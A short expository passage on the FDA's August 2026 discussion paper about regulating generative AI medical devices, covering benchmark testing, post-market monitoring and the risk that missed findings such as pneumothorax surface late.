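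FDA may evaluate generative models differently, including the vision-language and clinical language models that researchers have trained on counterfactuals. It published a discussion paper about generative models on 18 August 2026, with comments due by 19 October. The paper is a set of 26 questions, not guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). According to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, its possible approach combines benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use. One reason, quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, is that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample.

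The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This could be risky for missed findings, because a hospital would discover a missed pneumothorax only by following up patients the model had cleared, and some of them might already have been harmed by then.
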